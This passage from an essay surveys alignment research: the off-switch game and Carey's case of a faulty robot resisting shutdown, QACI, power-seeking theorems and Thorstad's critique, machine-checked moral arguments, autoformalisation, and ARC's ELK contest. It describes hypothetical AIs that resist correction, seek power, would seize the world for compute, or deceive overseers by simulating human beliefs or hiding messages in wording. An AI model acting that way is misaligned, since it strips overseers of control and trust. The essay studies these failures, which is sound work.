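| | Action has a 50% chance of being good | Action has a 95% chance of being good |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 1 | 9.1 |
| Waiting, human never errs | 5 | 9.5 |
| Waiting, human errs 10% of the time | 4.1 | 8.5 |
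| Waiting, human errs 50% of the time | 0.5 | 4.6 |

At 95% confidence, the robot stops deferring once the human errs more than about 4% of the time. If the human errs half the time, their decisions are no better than coin flips, so the robot gains nothing by letting them decide whether to switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human makes no errors, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also analysed a human whose mistakes get rarer as more is at stake. Their example of when a robot should not defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

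The game partly supports both sides of the old argument. A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist a human who might make a mistake, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. An uncertain robot has a reason to defer if people are good enough at judging its plans. But designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which plan to propose. In the paper's simulations, this problem got worse when the robot had more actions to choose from.

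"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that in its model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenged another of the theorem's assumptions, that the robot assigns correct probabilities to what people might want. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game.) People most need an off switch when they have made a mistake in building the robot, and that mistake could affect the probabilities.

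In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal chance, and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows which value is right. One time in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are higher than the safe action's value, so nothing the human says can change the robot's choice. In 5% of cases, the robot has the faulty code and the risky action is really worth −50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, and the other cases can't make up for that because no outcome is worth more than 2. The human therefore loses on average, whatever instructions they give.

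An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better than stopping. Carey then tried several repairs:

- Engineers can hard-code the robot to stop when told. The human then asks for the safe action and switches off any robot that disobeys. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the places where the switch works, the faulty one does so and the human loses again.
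- They can give the robot a large reward for stopping. The properly working robot then stops too, and nobody gets anything.
- They can pay the robot exactly what it expected to earn if it had carried on. This works if avoiding the switch costs a little, but fails if avoiding it earns a little, for example because the switch's parts are useful for something else.

Carey concluded that developers should look for designs in which shutdown depends on one small component they have checked, rather than on all of the robot's beliefs being right.

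Anyone could have stated the basic objection in a sentence, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the model as a subject for future work. The numbers were most useful for testing the proposed fixes. Each fix sounds sensible in prose, but working through a small case shows when it fails.

Later researchers made the game more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human's choice as a signal from which the robot learns, and allows for people whose reasoning is limited or who can't rank some options against each other. Both papers model human judgement more realistically, but Carey's objection still stands because a programmer could still give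 the robot the wrong beliefs.

### Goals written entirely in mathematics

Some researchers want to give an AI a goal that contains no words. They argue that an AI has to interpret words using its own concepts, which may change as it learns, whereas a formula stays the same. But nobody can write a formula for human values.

In 2012 Paul Christiano described a way around this, which he called indirect normativity. His formula defines a process by which a person would work out their values, rather than the values themselves. For the village choosing between its old well and a new one, Ana's informed score would become something like "the score Ana would write down after thinking for a million years, with any book or computer she asked for". To put this into mathematics, someone would record a great deal of data about Ana and define her by the programs that reproduce those data, with more weight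 on shorter programs. The formula would place this mathematical Ana in an ideal environment and let her think. The utility function she finally wrote would be the AI's goal.

No computer could run this process, so nobody knows what goal Christiano's formula defines, even though the definition is exact. The AI would have to estimate the result, much as a chess player can judge that a position is winning without working out every line of play.

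Tamsin Leake, of the research organisation Orthogonal, developed a similar plan called QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A researcher receives a file with a question, works for a fixed time, and saves an answer in another file. QACI's formula locates the two files in a mathematical model of the universe, replaces the question with a different one, and defines the answer the researcher would have given. One answer can lead to another question, so a series of short intervals can stand in for a very long period of thought. In the end, the researcher's answers define a function that scores the AI's possible actions.

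Leake explained the plan in a dialogue between characters from the anime *Evangelion*. The AI considers many hypotheses *h* about what the universe is like and where the AI is in it. The score of an action *a* has roughly this form:

score(*a*) = sum over all *h* of [probability of *h*] × [how well *h* matches our world] × [how good *a* is under *h*]

The AI chooses one action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then stops. Leake expects this command to build a better AI, which would do the rest.

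An invented example shows why the formula must find the right researcher. Suppose that multiplying the first two factors and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives a weight of 0.6 to a hypothesis with the right researcher and 0.4 to one in which the formula has found a similar file by a stranger. The researcher would score action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.5, but the stranger would score them at 0.1 and 0.8. A gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 and B gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. Because of the stranger's scores, the AI chooses B even though the right researcher would prefer A.

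Leake separates the problem of making the formula point to the right person in the right world from the problem of building an AI that is good at solving it. The dialogue assumes a solution to the second problem while working on the first. When one character asks how anyone would build such an AI, another answers that the lack of a published design is no evidence that the task is hard, because people would die shortly after somebody published one. This may be true, but it removes the usual way to tell whether a plan is progressing.

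The formula also leaves out the AI's effect on the world while it is calculating. Leake writes that if the AI could, it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for its problem. People would therefore have to isolate it so that it could affect the world only through its final answer. A correct definition of the goal would not make this isolation easier.

Readers objected to having a mathematical goal at all. One argued that no equation tells a rescue robot how to save somebody from a burning house. Another said they used little mathematics in moral reasoning and relied on a trained sense for features of a situation that no simple formula could capture. They wouldn't trust a formula to guide an AI if it couldn't guide their own decisions.

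These objections would be strong against a formula for goodness itself, but Christiano and Leake avoid writing one. The person inside the formula can reason with the trained sense that the reader describes. A similar objection still applies, because someone has to decide whether that person would still have good judgement after a million years alone, or after thousands of short intervals that each start with a file from the previous one. Mathematics can define the result of such a process, but people have to judge informally whether to accept it.

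No developer has publicly reported training a system to pursue either formula. Orthogonal expected its plan to fail in most possible futures but considered it worth pursuing because it thought the alternatives were worse.

### A formal account without its reasons

Stuart Armstrong also tried to write down how to combine a person's conflicting values into one result. He used symbols for how much weight a person gives a value and whether they endorse it. One reader thanked him for the effort but gave up partway through. The reader explained that there are countless ways to formalise human values, and that because Armstrong had presented his final choices without the goals behind them, it was impossible to tell whether the choices were good.

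The reader was first confused by a rule that a value could have a weight of 0 if the person had thought about it and found it either irrelevant or negative, because it seemed odd to treat the two alike. A later part of the account allowed negative endorsements, which might have explained the rule, but the reader couldn't tell what an endorsement represented. Perhaps negative endorsements were for things that people like but would prefer not to like, but then it was unclear how to describe someone who dislikes pain and is content to dislike it.

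Armstrong clarified part of this with an example about weight. One person wants to be thin, another wants to be fat, and a third wants not to care. If *R* is a reward for being thin, the first endorses *R* and the second endorses its opposite, −*R*. The third rejects both, which is why Armstrong needed negative endorsements. A single scale from "wants to be thin" to "wants to be fat" could not represent someone who wants not to care.

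He promised to make the account clearer, but added that not all of his choices had deep philosophical reasons. The reader answered that they didn't need to, and suggested that each part begin with a sentence about why the choice seemed sensible, then give the formula, and end with a practical example.

Q Home had been told to supply mathematics to get better feedback. Armstrong did supply it, but he lost a willing reader because he left out the prose. The example of three people with different attitudes to their weight explained his symbols better than the definitions had. Formalising had probably helped Armstrong notice the third person, but a reader needed to read about that person first to see what the symbols were for.

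### Whether most goals lead to power

Some AI researchers have long argued that intelligent machines would seek power whatever their goals, because money, resources and survival are useful for almost anything. Others replied that this argument projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this disagreement with theorems.

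They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formula for the power of a situation *s* is

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the greatest total reward a machine can collect from *s* onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the machine already is, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

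Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A machine that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, ½. A machine that can stay at a desk or move to a sofa picks whichever has the higher reward, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, ⅔. With nine places to choose from, its power would be 0.9.

The theorems also need an exact definition of "most goals". Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If off, desk and sofa have the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six arrangements. Being off is best in two of them, and the desk or the sofa is best in the other four. Staying on is therefore best in most arrangements, although nothing in the example refers to survival. Turner and colleagues proved that if a machine maximises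 its average reward in the long run and could reach several final states, avoiding any one of them is best under most arrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible, so staying alive is best for most goals.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" improved on the informal argument by showing that a preference for survival could come from the number of options in an environment, without any humanlike instinct. It also distinguished power, which is an average over goals, from what holds for most goals, which is a count. The two can differ, so the paper was able to give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals.

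The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" apply to machines that always choose the best action in a world with finitely many states. The paper predicts that its main conclusions hold more widely, and conjectures that such machines would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but it doesn't prove this. It also says that it is not yet formally understood whether, when or why a machine that seeks power in the paper's sense would take power from anyone else.

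In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this gap is too wide for the theorems to support fears about human extinction. He separates the claim that power would help agents with many different goals from the stronger claim that many agents would pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

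He raises three objections. First, the theorems are about whether a machine would avoid being shut down, while the case for catastrophe requires a machine that seeks to disempower people. A machine with power in Turner's sense is well placed to achieve its goals, but its goal could be harmless, such as saving the whales.

Second, Thorstad imagines designers replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the machine can move between but never leave. In all of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With eight sheep-counting states and only a desk and a sofa outside, one of the sheep-counting states is best in 80% of arrangements. If the count predicts what machines will do, designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If a clever machine would treat counting sheep as equivalent to being off, the count doesn't predict what it will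 do, and the original count of ways to stay on may not either.

Third, the number of arrangements of values that favour an action doesn't show how likely a machine is to have one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list of options, three quarters of the possible arrangements put a crime first, but he is no more likely to commit one. He didn't get his values at random from his upbringing, and he expects that an AI won't get its values at random from training.

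The Dreamland example is very effective because it uses the theorem's own method to reach a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. The old lady argument shows that the count isn't enough, but it doesn't show that training will produce good values. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect training to prefer shutting down to disempowering humanity, but his opponents doubt this. Turner and colleagues had already noted that some arrangements might be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it might still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking, and the theorems don't settle whether it is.

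Thorstad had listed five objections in an earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Making this case in detail required a philosopher willing to work through the proofs, which other readers had struggled with. One who had studied the theorems at length suspected that very few people understood them or knew which environments they covered. Another admitted putting off a follow-up for too long because they were afraid of the mathematics. In that follow-up, Turner extended the results to many machines that don't choose the best action, including some that settle for a good enough one.

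By then Turner had come to doubt the assumptions behind the original theorems. In March 2024 he posted *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* on LessWrong. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) He rejected the common belief that training a system with rewards produces a system that tries to maximise reward. Similarly, a child praised for reading may come to love books rather than praise. He wrote that because of this belief he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems".

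Turner regretted using a perfectly optimal machine as a model of a trained one, though he didn't say the proofs were wrong and still thought the theorems had interesting implications. A reader had questioned the model years earlier without using any mathematics. The reader pointed out that the best possible policy for human reproduction would probably include being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time, but he later wrote that the reader had been right and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less useful.

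## What happened when moral arguments were checked by computer

Few people worked through Turner's proofs, but computers check the steps of a proof very well. Programs that do this are called proof assistants, and two widely used ones are Isabelle and Lean. Mathematicians use them mainly for theorems, but for more than a decade a few logicians have also used them to check arguments about God and morality.

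### From prose to axioms

Take this short moral argument:

1. Flattery is a form of deception.
2. The chatbot's compliment to Ana was flattery.
3. So the chatbot's compliment to Ana was wrong.

To encode it, someone first chooses a logic, which determines what kinds of sentence they can write and which steps they can take. Ordinary logic is enough here. They then write F*x* for "*x* is flattery", D*x* for "*x* is deception", W*x* for "*x* is wrong" and *c* for the compliment. The first two lines become axioms, and the third is the statement to prove:

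- Axiom 1: ∀*x* (F*x* → D*x*), or "for everything, if it is flattery, it is deception"
- Axiom 2: F*c*
- To prove: W*c*

An automatic prover finds no proof. A model finder, which searches for a small imaginary world where the axioms are true and the conclusion is false, quickly finds one. That world contains only the compliment, which is flattery and deception but isn't wrong. The argument therefore also needs the premise ∀*x* (D*x* → W*x*), or "all deception is wrong", which most readers will have supplied without noticing. With this premise added, the prover finds a proof at once.

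Once the premise is written down, someone can object that planning a surprise party involves deception and isn't wrong. If they add this as an axiom, the axioms contradict each other. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the prover can also prove that the compliment was not wrong. The author might weaken the premise to say that deception is wrong if the deceived person would object on finding out. This removes the contradiction, but the argument then needs another premise, that Ana would object.

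A person, not the computer, has to find a missing premise that is strong enough to support the conclusion and still believable. Adding "The compliment was wrong" as a premise would also make the argument valid, but it would simply assume the conclusion.

Arguments about what people ought to do usually need a richer logic. In the simplest logic of obligation, "you ought to do *x*" means that you do *x* in every ideal world. Since you keep your promises in every ideal world, "if you break your promise, you ought to apologise" is true in this logic, but so is "if you break your promise, you ought to burn down the house". To tell these apart, someone encoding an argument needs a logic with a separate symbol for what ought to happen once something else has gone wrong.

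### Gödel's missing clause

In 1970 Kurt Gödel confidentially showed a short proof of God's existence to the logician Dana Scott. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, and word spread. He still feels embarrassed about this, according to Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*. The proof's one undefined term is "positive", which Gödel applied to properties and meant in a moral and aesthetic sense. He used it, along with the idea of necessity, in these definitions:

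- A being is **God-like** if it has every positive property.
- A property is an **essence** of a thing if it necessarily implies every property that the thing has.
- A thing has **necessary existence** if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it.

One axiom is that either a property or its opposite is positive, but not both. Another is that any property necessarily implied by a positive property is also positive. A third is that necessary existence is positive.

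These axioms contradict each other. Nothing is different from itself, so it is trivially true that everything different from itself has every other property. Being different from itself is therefore an essence of everything under Gödel's definition. Necessary existence would then require something to be different from itself, so nothing can have it, and it too trivially implies every property. Since necessary existence is positive, every property it implies is also positive, including opposites.

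An automatic prover called Leo-II found the contradiction in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody had noticed it before, and that they needed a long time to understand and verify the machine's refutation. The philosopher Robert Adams had come close, remarking that a property nothing can have would be an essence of everything and that undesirable conclusions followed. Scott's version avoids the contradiction by requiring a thing to have its own essences. Scott added this clause because it seemed natural, without knowing it was needed, and historians have since found it in Gödel's earlier notes.

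Timothy Chow called the contradiction a "minor, fixable bug", and Benzmüller replied in *Odifreddi* (2022), a mailing-list discussion, that as far as he knew nobody had reported it before Leo-II. Both points seem fair. Many people had studied the argument without finding the contradiction, but the repair takes only a few symbols and gives nobody a new reason to accept or reject the conclusion.

Scott's version has consistent axioms but a more serious problem: they imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result philosophers call modal collapse. Suppose the village decides to dig a new well. A God-like being then has the property of existing in a world where the village decides this. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so it necessarily implies all the being's properties, including this one. Since a God-like being necessarily exists, the village could not have decided otherwise.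 The philosopher Howard Sobel pointed out the collapse in 1987 without a theorem prover.

Many philosophers consider modal collapse a good reason to reject the axioms, because it leaves no room for choice or chance. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted it. The computer confirmed that the collapse follows from the axioms, but this doesn't settle whether it is a defect.

A consistency check also doesn't show that "positive" means anything moral. A model finder showed that the repaired axioms are consistent by producing a world with a single, God-like being. The positive properties in this world are the ones that the being has. Benzmüller and Scott also restated the axioms for negative properties and proved that an evil being necessarily exists, but this being has the same properties as the God-like one because they had changed only the label.

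A recent result shows how easily an encoding can go further than its author intended. Gödel wrote in a footnote that any number of positive properties combine into another positive property. Taken literally, "any number" includes none and one. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, shows that this reading, together with the axiom about opposites, is enough to prove that a God-like being is possible:

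1. Combining no properties gives a property that everything has, such as being identical to itself, so this property is positive.
2. Combining all the positive properties gives the property of being God-like, so this is positive too.
3. If a God-like being were impossible, being God-like would apply to exactly the same things as being different from itself, namely nothing.
4. "Combining" being God-like with no other property would then make being different from itself positive, because the encoding treats properties that necessarily apply to the same things as interchangeable here.
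5. Being identical to itself and being different from itself would then both be positive, although they are opposites.

The proof works only if the axiom allows combining zero properties, which Benzmüller comments is arguably more than the footnote was meant to cover. Every step is valid, but a reader still has to ask whether Gödel meant to count zero as a number of properties.

### What Gewirth had left out

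The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all must accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. If he was right, people who deny others these rights are making a logical mistake. In 2014 András Kornai proposed using the argument to ensure that a very capable AI respects human rights. In outline, it runs:

1. I act for some purpose.
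2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which others ought not to interfere with.
6. So every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, using a logic that can express what someone ought to do after breaking a rule. To make the proof work, they had to add some premises and make others more precise. They explain each of these premises in the comments of the file containing the encoding, *Theory GewirthArgument*.

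| Premise | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Anyone who is an agent from one point of view is an agent from every point of view. | Lets agents recognise each other |
| If something is possible, it ought to happen, given that an agent necessarily regards it as good. | Leads from a necessary good to an obligation |
| If something ought to happen, it ought to be possible. | Strengthens the familiar rule that "ought" implies "can" |
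| Somebody interferes with something if and only if it cannot happen. | Leads from possibility to other people's duties |
| A person can have freedom and well-being, and can also lack them. | Meets the logic's rule that nothing impossible or unavoidable is obligatory |

The proof depends mostly on the second premise. Gewirth's critics have long objected that needing something doesn't give a person a right to it. In the encoding, this step is valid because the premise turns what Ana needs into something that ought to happen, without specifying who ought to bring it about. If the premise stated only that Ana ought to look after her own well-being, it would give Ben no duty. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller described the premise they used as the weakest they had found so far that would complete the proof. Critics can now point to the line they reject, but their objection is to the same step as before.

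The premise about interference is also odd. Taken literally, it implies that if a drought makes it impossible for Ana to be well, somebody must be interfering with her. The proof uses the premise to replace "Ana's well-being is possible" with "nobody interferes with Ana's well-being", which brings other people into the argument. Someone could probably write a better premise, but would then have to check that the proof still works.

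The model finder produced an example with two possible worlds and a single inhabitant in which all the axioms hold, so the axioms do not contradict each other. But the theory is about respecting other people, so a case with two agents who want incompatible things would have been a more informative test.

Gewirth's conclusion also turned out to have two versions. In the weaker one, each agent can truthfully claim, "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." In the stronger one, each agent must also accept that everyone else has this right. Only the stronger version would protect anyone, and the 2018 encoding did not include a proof of it until April 2019. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) gives the weaker formula in the main text but the stronger one in the figure showing the proof. Isabelle can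 verify both formulas, but only a reader who compares them with the English can notice that they make different claims.

The 2019 paper calls the problems in Gewirth's argument minor and states that it doesn't aim to defend his theory. An ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises in the table and a few others, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or argue that the encoding misrepresents Gewirth. Gewirth also thought that no agent could consistently reject the premises, which the proof doesn't establish.

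### Translation by language models

Encoding Gewirth's argument required specialists, but a language model can now translate a page of prose into code for Lean, a proof checker, in minutes. Researchers call this autoformalisation. Its usefulness depends on how often the code means the same as the prose.

A program can compare two versions of an argument if both are already formal. Benzmüller used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate the whole set of Gödel experiments from one proof assistant, Isabelle, to another, Lean, and a program then confirmed that all 548 pairs of statements matched. Nobody can run the same test when one version is in English. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) describes automatically judging whether an informal statement and its formal version have the same meaning as a fundamental challenge.

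Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often models faithfully translate mathematics into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. They first checked whether each translation compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed. Two language models then graded how faithful it was to the original. A system based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and correct its own errors, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the graders accepted its translations of only 57.7% of them. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong.

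Giving the system Lean's error messages helped it produce many more translations that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional ones. A system that keeps revising a statement until it compiles may change what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it had only one attempt and no tools. A further review found that only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations were really wrong, so the true share of correct translations is probably higher than 83%. But Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work. Zhang and colleagues had tested this review method against human judgements, but on translations by older systems.

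These figures are for mathematics, and no comparable rate for moral arguments seems to have been published. Moral arguments are probably harder to translate, because most terms in a mathematics textbook have standard definitions, many of them already in Lean's library, whereas translating Gewirth requires choosing what "well-being" and "interfere" mean. Even in mathematics, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of the translations.

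The chance of an error also grows with the number of statements to translate. The encoding of Gewirth's argument has nine axioms and two definitions, not counting the underlying logic. If a model translated each correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eleven right in 57% of attempts. At 83% accuracy, it would do so in 13%.

An argument can also change in translation even if each sentence seems reasonable. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that most evaluations cover single statements, and that researchers have only recently begun to ask whether models silently repair invalid reasoning. Finding a missing premise is the most useful thing an author can learn from the exercise, and a silent repair hides it. If a model translating the argument about flattery adds "all deception is wrong" without mentioning it, Lean will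 accept the proof and the author won't know that the original argument was incomplete.

Models can now translate ideas into code with little effort, which makes the formality requirement easier to meet but shifts much of the work to checking the translation. An author like Q Home could now submit code that compiles, although neither the author nor most readers could tell whether it matched the idea. Another model could translate the code back into English, but Zhang and colleagues warn that different models' errors are correlated, so the second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

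People who can't read code can do part of the checking if someone lists the premises in plain words. For example, they can see without Isabelle that a drought isn't a person interfering. Someone on an alignment forum suggested encoding the main argument for each approach to AI safety and comparing the assumptions each one needs. Another person replied, correctly, that formal methods don't question assumptions, but people who read the list can. A reader who wants more precision from an informal proposal could ask for this list first, and for the code only if the argument depends on a step that is hard to follow in prose.

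## How informal proposals have been judged by counterexample and experiment

When a proposal's premises are stated in plain words, a critic can look for a case in which they hold and things still go wrong. Paul Christiano built a research method around this kind of search. In 2021 he described alternating between thinking of a training method that might keep an AI safe and trying to tell a plausible story in which the same training produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One such story, even an unlikely one, was enough to send him looking for a better method, as long as it didn't contradict anything known about AI or the world.

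The stories can also be flawed. In one, an AI predicted the world by simulating it atom by atom and never formed the concepts people would need to question it. Christiano then noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He changed the story so that the AI used a coarser but still alien model of the world, and the same danger arose.

Christiano admitted that he hadn't stated the problem precisely, since he had no definition of a plausible failure story, but he didn't think he needed one. When he couldn't find a way for a vague method to fail, he filled in more details, which made failures easier to find. At best he hoped for convincing arguments that people had tried for years to break, and he didn't expect a proof of safety. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%.

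### One round of the game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented this method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail. The three wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded. Their problem, usually called ELK, is how to make an AI report what it knows when people can't check. They thought honest answers to even narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very capable AI, though ELK isn't itself a theory of values.

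In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many sequences of actions and predicts what a camera would show after each one. People judge some of these predicted videos, the AI learns to imitate their judgements, and it then carries out the sequence that scores best. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

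To predict that video, the AI must have worked out somewhere that the camera would be filming a picture. The builder wants to get at this knowledge, and the round goes as follows:

1. The builder adds a "reporter", a part that reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple break-ins, where they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also be honest about complicated ones.
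2. The breaker supplies a test case. The AI and the people both understand the world through a network of linked facts, but not the same one. The AI's network might record what is at each point in space, while the people's records whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get, a "direct translator". It finds the diamond among the AI's points and reports its location in the people's terms.
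4. The breaker describes another reporter that the training might produce, a "human simulator". It works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Both reporters answer every question about the simple break-ins correctly, so training on those break-ins favours neither if the labels are correct. When the thief leaves a picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. Human labelling errors make training favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 simple videos and get five wrong, a perfect translator agrees with 995 of the labels and a perfect simulator with all 1,000.

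Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a real AI wouldn't reason through one tidy network of facts. But they argued that an AI could work this way, so a method meant for the worst case has to handle it, and they doubted that a messier AI would be easier to make honest. The breaker's case shows only that the builder has given no reason to expect a translator, not that training would produce a simulator. Anyone can follow the argument without knowing the mathematics of such networks.

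### A contest for ideas in prose

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* opened the game to the public, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample described so far. An entry had to force the breaker to specify something new about the test case, but it didn't have to solve the problem. The rule mentioned neither definitions nor proofs. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the EA Forum, recommended the contest partly because it called for a single move and counter-move and welcomed naive questions.

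The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in prizes for eight people, from 30 distinct proposals by 25 people. The contest received 197 proposals in all. According to the Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 of them, about one in six, won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, out of a possible $50,000. These prizes averaged about $7,800. Another 24 proposals received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, bringing the total awarded to $274,000.

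ARC grouped about 90% of the entries into families, according to the counterexamples that defeated them. Some of the main ones were:

| Idea for getting an honest reporter | How it could still fail | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The reporter varies its answers at random among possibilities that fit the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters that would help another AI predict people's beliefs | The reporter contains a human simulator in scrambled form | Honourable mention |
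| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | The reporter hides messages in its choice of words | Honourable mention |
| The same, with controls on wording and consistency | The reporter hides messages in details that nobody can check | Prize |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when little has changed | A small change inside the AI can stand for a large change in the world | Prize |
| Compress the AI's knowledge before the reporter sees it | The best compression may itself simulate a person | Prize |

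Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter for large, sudden changes in its answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking half as long each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. A human simulator would report the diamond missing nine times and then suddenly report it safe. A direct translator would hardly change its answer, because the ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, so the penalty would seem to favour it. ARC replied that the AI might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to make sudden changes too.

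Even the prizewinning ideas failed in the worst case, although ARC sometimes had to make extra pessimistic assumptions to break them. Some entries offered perspectives and tricks that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that not winning a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

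The contest is good evidence that people can sort many informal proposals by reasons that others can inspect. Even very sketchy ideas got a reply. One entrant, commenting on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, posted some "hand-wavy" stubs that ARC had thought were broadly covered by existing counterexamples. The contest is weaker evidence about how outsiders fare. Two of the winners, Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, had discussed the original document with its authors, and Abram Demski also won a prize. ARC had also chosen one problem, fixed a test case and published a list of known failures beforehand. A forum that receives proposals about every aspect of values has no such list, but a moderator could write one for the most common kinds of proposal and ask newcomers how their idea handles each failure. This would save readers time, and authors could answer without using mathematics.

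### ARC's turn to mathematics

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or at least see clearly why it was hard. Within that year, the Alignment Research Center released a paper called *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and described the paper's subject as an open problem central to the Center's approach to ELK.

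The presumption of independence is the habit of treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason not to. Suppose two parts of a circuit each output 1 for half of all inputs. With no other information, a sensible estimate is that both output 1 for a quarter of inputs. If we then notice that the parts read the same switch in the same way, the estimate rises to a half. Neither estimate is proved, but the second is better. ARC wanted rules for such estimates that would be as definite as the rules of proof.

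In the vault example, an argument of this kind might explain that the camera usually shows a diamond because a diamond is there and reflects light into the lens. If a new plan led to the same picture for a different reason, the explanation would no longer account for it, and the system could raise an alarm without anyone having to translate the AI's concepts into human ones.

In February 2025, ARC's Eric Neyman published a conjecture about when such explanations exist. It concerns circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3*n* bits. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 should do so. It would be an astonishing coincidence if none did, unless something in the circuit's structure prevented it. The conjecture is that every circuit in which none do has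 an explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that for at least 99% of random circuits the same check will reject every proposed explanation.

This is far removed from the example of a diamond in a vault, and ARC does not appear to have published a method that solves ELK. But years of argument in prose had suggested which concept to formalize. Someone who had to start with mathematics might have spent those years defining "honest answer" instead.

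### When a technical objection is good news

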